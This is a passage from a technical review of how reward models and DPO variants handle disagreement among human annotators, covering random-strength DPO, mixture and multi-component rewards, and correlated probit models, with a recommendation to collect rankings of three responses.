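| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The lognormal version did at least as well as DPO in every comparison, but only its gain with Pythia on PRISM was statistically significant. The gamma version had the largest gains, but it also had the largest losses, which were 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. On PRISM, both versions widened the average probability gap between preferred and rejected responses across demographic groups.

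These gains are hard to attribute to differences between annotators. In DPO, $\beta$ also determines how far the policy moves from the reference model, and Imai and colleagues ran ordinary DPO only with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1. To isolate the effect of learning the distribution, they also trained versions that draw $\beta$ from a fixed distribution with about the same average. But learning the distribution can also change its average, which might help or hurt by itself. They also interpret the learned variance, which was lower on Anthropic HH than on the other two datasets, as a measure of how much preference strength varies. But in pairwise comparisons, a random strength only changes the shape of the curve that turns a reward gap into a probability, and careless labels would flatten that curve in much the same way.

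### Why strength alone cannot repair duplication

Suppose "dog", "cat" and "feline" have the same reward $r$. An annotator with strength $\beta$ gives each the weight $e^{\beta r}$, and so chooses each with probability 1/3. Averaging over any distribution of strengths still gives 1/3, but the share of "dog" should be close to 1/2.

Unequal rewards do not help, because any positive strength makes the response with the higher reward more probable in every choice set. Suppose 60% of annotators are cat lovers and the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. To match these shares, a model with random strength must give "dog" the highest reward, just as an ordinary logit does. The model can violate IIA, but it cannot make "dog" the most probable response in the set of three and the less probable one in the pair.

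The method uses a single reward with a random multiplier, which is a mixed logit with only one feature, so the approximation theorem's guarantee does not extend to it. The limitations section of *MixDPO* acknowledges that the model represents disagreement about how much quality matters, but not about what quality is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) also combines one shared reward with a scale that varies, so it has the same restriction.

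### Rewards with several components

To keep the share of "dog" near 1/2, a model needs tastes that can point in different directions. Several recent reward models give annotator $u$ the reward

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

where all annotators share the component rewards $\phi_k$ and differ in the weights $w_{uk}$. In the pet example, one component could reward naming a dog and another naming a cat. "Cat" and "feline" would score almost the same on both, so they would divide the cat lovers' choices and take few from the dog lovers.

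LoRe, a 2025 method that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes and builds on, learns the components as directions in the embedding space of an existing reward model. It fits them to pairs that record who made each choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier methods of this kind for treating each annotator's weights as known exactly, although they may rest on little data. It estimates a distribution for the weights instead. *FaST* (2025) keeps the component rewards fixed and learns only the weights, from each user's choices among several responses to a questionnaire.

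These methods are mainly for predicting what a particular user wants. A developer who trains one policy for everybody still has to combine the different rewards, and averaging them does not always produce the majority's order. Suppose 60% of annotators favour cat answers by 4 and 40% favour "dog" by 4. The average rewards are 2.4 for each cat answer and 1.6 for "dog", which matches the majority's order. If the dog lovers instead favour "dog" by 8, its average rises to 3.2, above the cat answers. The model measures these gaps relative to the noise in each person's choices, so an annotator may count for more just by choosing more consistently.

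Mixture models assume a small number of types instead. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes EM-DPO, which trains one policy for each type. It first uses each annotator's choices to estimate the probability that the annotator belongs to each type. It then trains every policy on all the data, weighting each annotator's choices by the annotator's probability of belonging to that policy's type, and repeats both steps. The method accepts choices from sets of any size.

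They tested it on simulated annotators from four countries, whose answers followed national opinion polls. Each annotator answered 32 questions. EM-DPO predicted preferences with an average accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for ordinary DPO, so finding the types hardly improved the predictions. It was more useful for fairness, because when they combined the policies to limit the worst loss to any country, that loss was about half as large as with ordinary DPO.

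Similar types are difficult to separate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits mixtures of Bradley–Terry models to the preferences of language models themselves. In its simulations, the algorithm usually recovered the true types but failed when there were many types with highly correlated scores or when noise dominated the data.

### What pairs reveal about tastes

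Anonymous pairwise comparisons can completely hide differences in taste. Chidambaram and colleagues consider a population in which half of the annotators have the taste vector $a$ and the other half have $-a$. The share of the first half that prefers one response always equals the share of the second half that prefers the other, so every pair splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about any of the features. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about the annotators, the standard kind of estimator cannot recover the variance of reward gaps across people, even from unlimited pairs.

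One choice from each annotator is enough to estimate how tastes differ if the choice sets contain at least three responses. This follows from a 2012 theorem about mixed logit by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which requires that the features vary continuously around zero, that extreme tastes are not too common (normally distributed tastes qualify), and that annotators' tastes are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see. Chatbot users who write their own prompts probably violate the last condition, because people with different tastes ask about different things.

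Chidambaram and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated personalities choosing among short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the personalities had exactly opposite tastes, and each simulated annotator made one choice. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality ranked a pair of phrases correctly.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
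|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices from pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from sets of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using sets of three phrases improved the results for the two opposite personalities, but they stayed far below what was possible when the types were known. Some of the improvement may have come from a choice among three phrases carrying more information than a choice between two.

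Pairs are more informative when developers know which ones came from the same person. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that asking the same annotator a question twice separates lasting differences in taste from momentary noise. In the two equal groups with $m = 2$, two different annotators disagree about "dog" and "cat" half the time, but the same annotator, asked twice, gives different answers only 21% of the time. If everyone were guessing, both figures would be 50%. The result assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the annotator's taste. If annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, tastes will look more stable than they are.

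Each annotator's choices across different pairs can also show which responses appeal to the same people. In this population, "dog" beats both "cat" and "feline" in separate comparisons for 39.5% of annotators, compared with 25% if the two results were unrelated. Community Alignment averages about 65 choices per annotator, so it contains some evidence of this kind. But Chidambaram and colleagues note that fully working out one person's tastes from pairs takes a number of varied comparisons that grows with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model.

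### Correlated probit

The correlated probit model assumes that the utilities of all responses follow a joint normal distribution, and estimates their means and covariances from choices without needing a list of features. If many people who like "cat" also like "feline", the two utilities get a high correlation.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues ask what data this requires. The share of people who prefer response $i$ to response $j$ is

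$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the mean utilities, and $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. If all means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. They prove that the problem does not depend on equal means. For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances always give the same pair shares.

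Counting parameters makes this plausible. Only differences in utility affect choices, and multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves the choices unchanged. After allowing for this, a model of $n$ responses has $n(n-1)/2 + n - 2$ free parameters, but there are only $n(n-1)/2$ pair shares. With three responses, there are four parameters and three shares.

Rankings of three responses supply the missing information. Each annotator's two independent utility differences define a point in a plane. Three lines through the origin, one for each pair of responses, divide the plane into six wedges, and each wedge corresponds to one ranking. A pair share gives only the total probability on one side of a line. Different normal distributions can have the same totals but different probabilities for the individual wedges.

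To recover the distribution, the proof first uses the pair shares to find each mean difference in units of its standard deviation. It then uses the probability of a wedge to find the correlation between two of the differences, which are more likely to be positive together when their correlation is higher. The difference between $i$ and $k$ is the sum of the differences between $i$ and $j$ and between $j$ and $k$, and this constraint fixes the relative sizes of the three. With more than three responses, groups of three that share a pair link all the estimates.

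In the pet example, if the utilities are normal with equal means and variances, a share of 0.45 for "dog" in the set of three implies a correlation of about 0.9 between the utilities of "cat" and "feline".

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the required data "best-of-three", but the winners of one set of three are not enough. They provide only two independent shares for four parameters. The proof uses the probabilities of complete rankings, which developers can either observe directly or compute by combining three-way choices with pairs:

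$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \text{ over } k) - P(j \text{ is the best of three}).$$

The subtraction works because $j$ can beat $k$ without being the best of the three only if $i$ beats them both.

### How many rankings it takes

Their algorithm needs a number of rankings that grows roughly as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to estimate every mean and covariance to within $\varepsilon$. They also prove that this growth is unavoidable, because each pair of responses must appear in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations. For 1,000 responses and an error of 0.1, $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million. A dataset in which most responses appear only once cannot meet this requirement, so a practical model would have to predict covariances from the text.

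The theorem's bound also grows with $1/\gamma^{24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Near-duplicates make $\gamma$ small. When the utilities of "cat" and "feline" have a correlation of 0.99, each ranking with "dog" in the middle has a probability of about 1.6%, compared with 1/6 if the utilities were independent. This difference raises the bound by a factor of more than $10^{24}$. The algorithm may need far fewer rankings in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

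A single normal distribution also cannot represent every pattern of tastes. Under correlated probit, a majority prefers $i$ to $j$ exactly when $i$ has the higher mean, so majority preferences can never form a cycle. The model also rules out some patterns without cycles. In the earlier example, 60% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 55% prefer A to C, but a correlated probit that fits the first two percentages would require at least 60% for A over C. Mixed logit can represent both patterns because it can combine several types of annotator. The cyclic example from Procaccia and colleagues is a mixture of three logit models.

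When the probit model fits, its means are a sensible basis for rewards, because they order responses by majority preference and adding a near-duplicate does not change that order. In the population with 60% cat lovers, if the correlation between "cat" and "feline" is near 1, the model can give "dog" a 40% share both in the set of three and in a pair with either one. "Dog" then has the lowest mean of the three.

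### Films, jokes and sushi

In their main experiment, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues took six options that a person had ranked or rated, gave the model the person's ranking of four, and had it predict the order of the other two. Logit cannot use the four known preferences because it assigns everyone the same average utilities.

On artificial data with correlated utilities, the probit model trained on sets of three predicted much better than logit or a probit model trained on pairs. With equal means and a strong pattern of positive and negative correlations, its median accuracy was 79%, while the other two each scored 50%, the level expected by chance. With random correlations, it scored 67%, logit 50% and the probit model trained on pairs 51%. When the options also differed in average popularity, logit did better than chance, and the advantage under random correlations shrank to 71% against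 63%. Without correlations there was no advantage, and the probit model trained on pairs found correlations that did not exist.

The real data were film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, joke ratings, and sushi rankings. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues describe the improvement over logit as modest, but their results show almost no improvement. To the nearest percentage point, the median accuracy of the probit model trained on sets of three equalled that of logit in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and features. It was two points higher for one sushi dataset and one point lower for one version of MovieLens. The researchers attribute the small differences to strong average preferences, which logit already captures. The probit model trained on pairs did worse than logit in all 16 cases, so estimating correlations from pairs reduced accuracy.

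The estimated correlations look reasonable. People who liked *Spider-Man* tended to like its sequel (a correlation of 0.56), while *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor* tended to appeal to different people (−0.41).

Correlations mattered more when choosing a set of options. The researchers used each model to find the sushi menu of a given size that would give diners the highest expected utility from their favourite item on it. The best menu of one was fatty tuna under every random utility model. Under logit, the best menu of two added ordinary tuna, which is also popular but appeals to many of the same people. Under the probit model trained on sets of three, the best menu of two was ordinary tuna and sea urchin. Many people dislike sea urchin, but those who love it tend to care less for tuna. More people in the test data had their favourite sushi on this menu than on the logit menu. An assistant has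 to make a similar choice when it shows a user two drafts.

None of these datasets contains language model responses. The experiments also used existing rankings and ratings instead of asking people to choose from sets of different sizes. The experiments therefore test whether a person's tastes help predict their other preferences, not whether the model corrects the rewards of near-duplicate responses.

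### Which data to collect

Choices among three or more responses can distort an ordinary logit fit, but they also provide the data needed to estimate correlations. Pairwise comparisons avoid vote splitting, but if they are anonymous, they cannot show which responses appeal to the same people. Developers who collect only pairs because their reward model assumes IIA therefore lack the data they would need to replace that assumption.

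Complete rankings of three largely avoid this conflict. In the population with 60% cat lovers, "dog" comes first in 40% of rankings, last in 60%, and never in the middle. Splitting these rankings into pairs gives the correct 60% for "feline" over "dog", so a developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs. Unlike first choices alone, the rankings also show that "cat" and "feline" appeal to the same people, because "dog" is never in the middle. If the three utilities were independent and equally distributed, "dog" would be in the middle in a third of rankings.

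Rankings take longer to collect than pairs, but not every prompt needs one. Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking annotators to repeat their judgments on only a small part of a dataset and using ordinary pairs for the rest. Developers could likewise collect rankings of three responses for a small part of the dataset, and record which annotator made each one.
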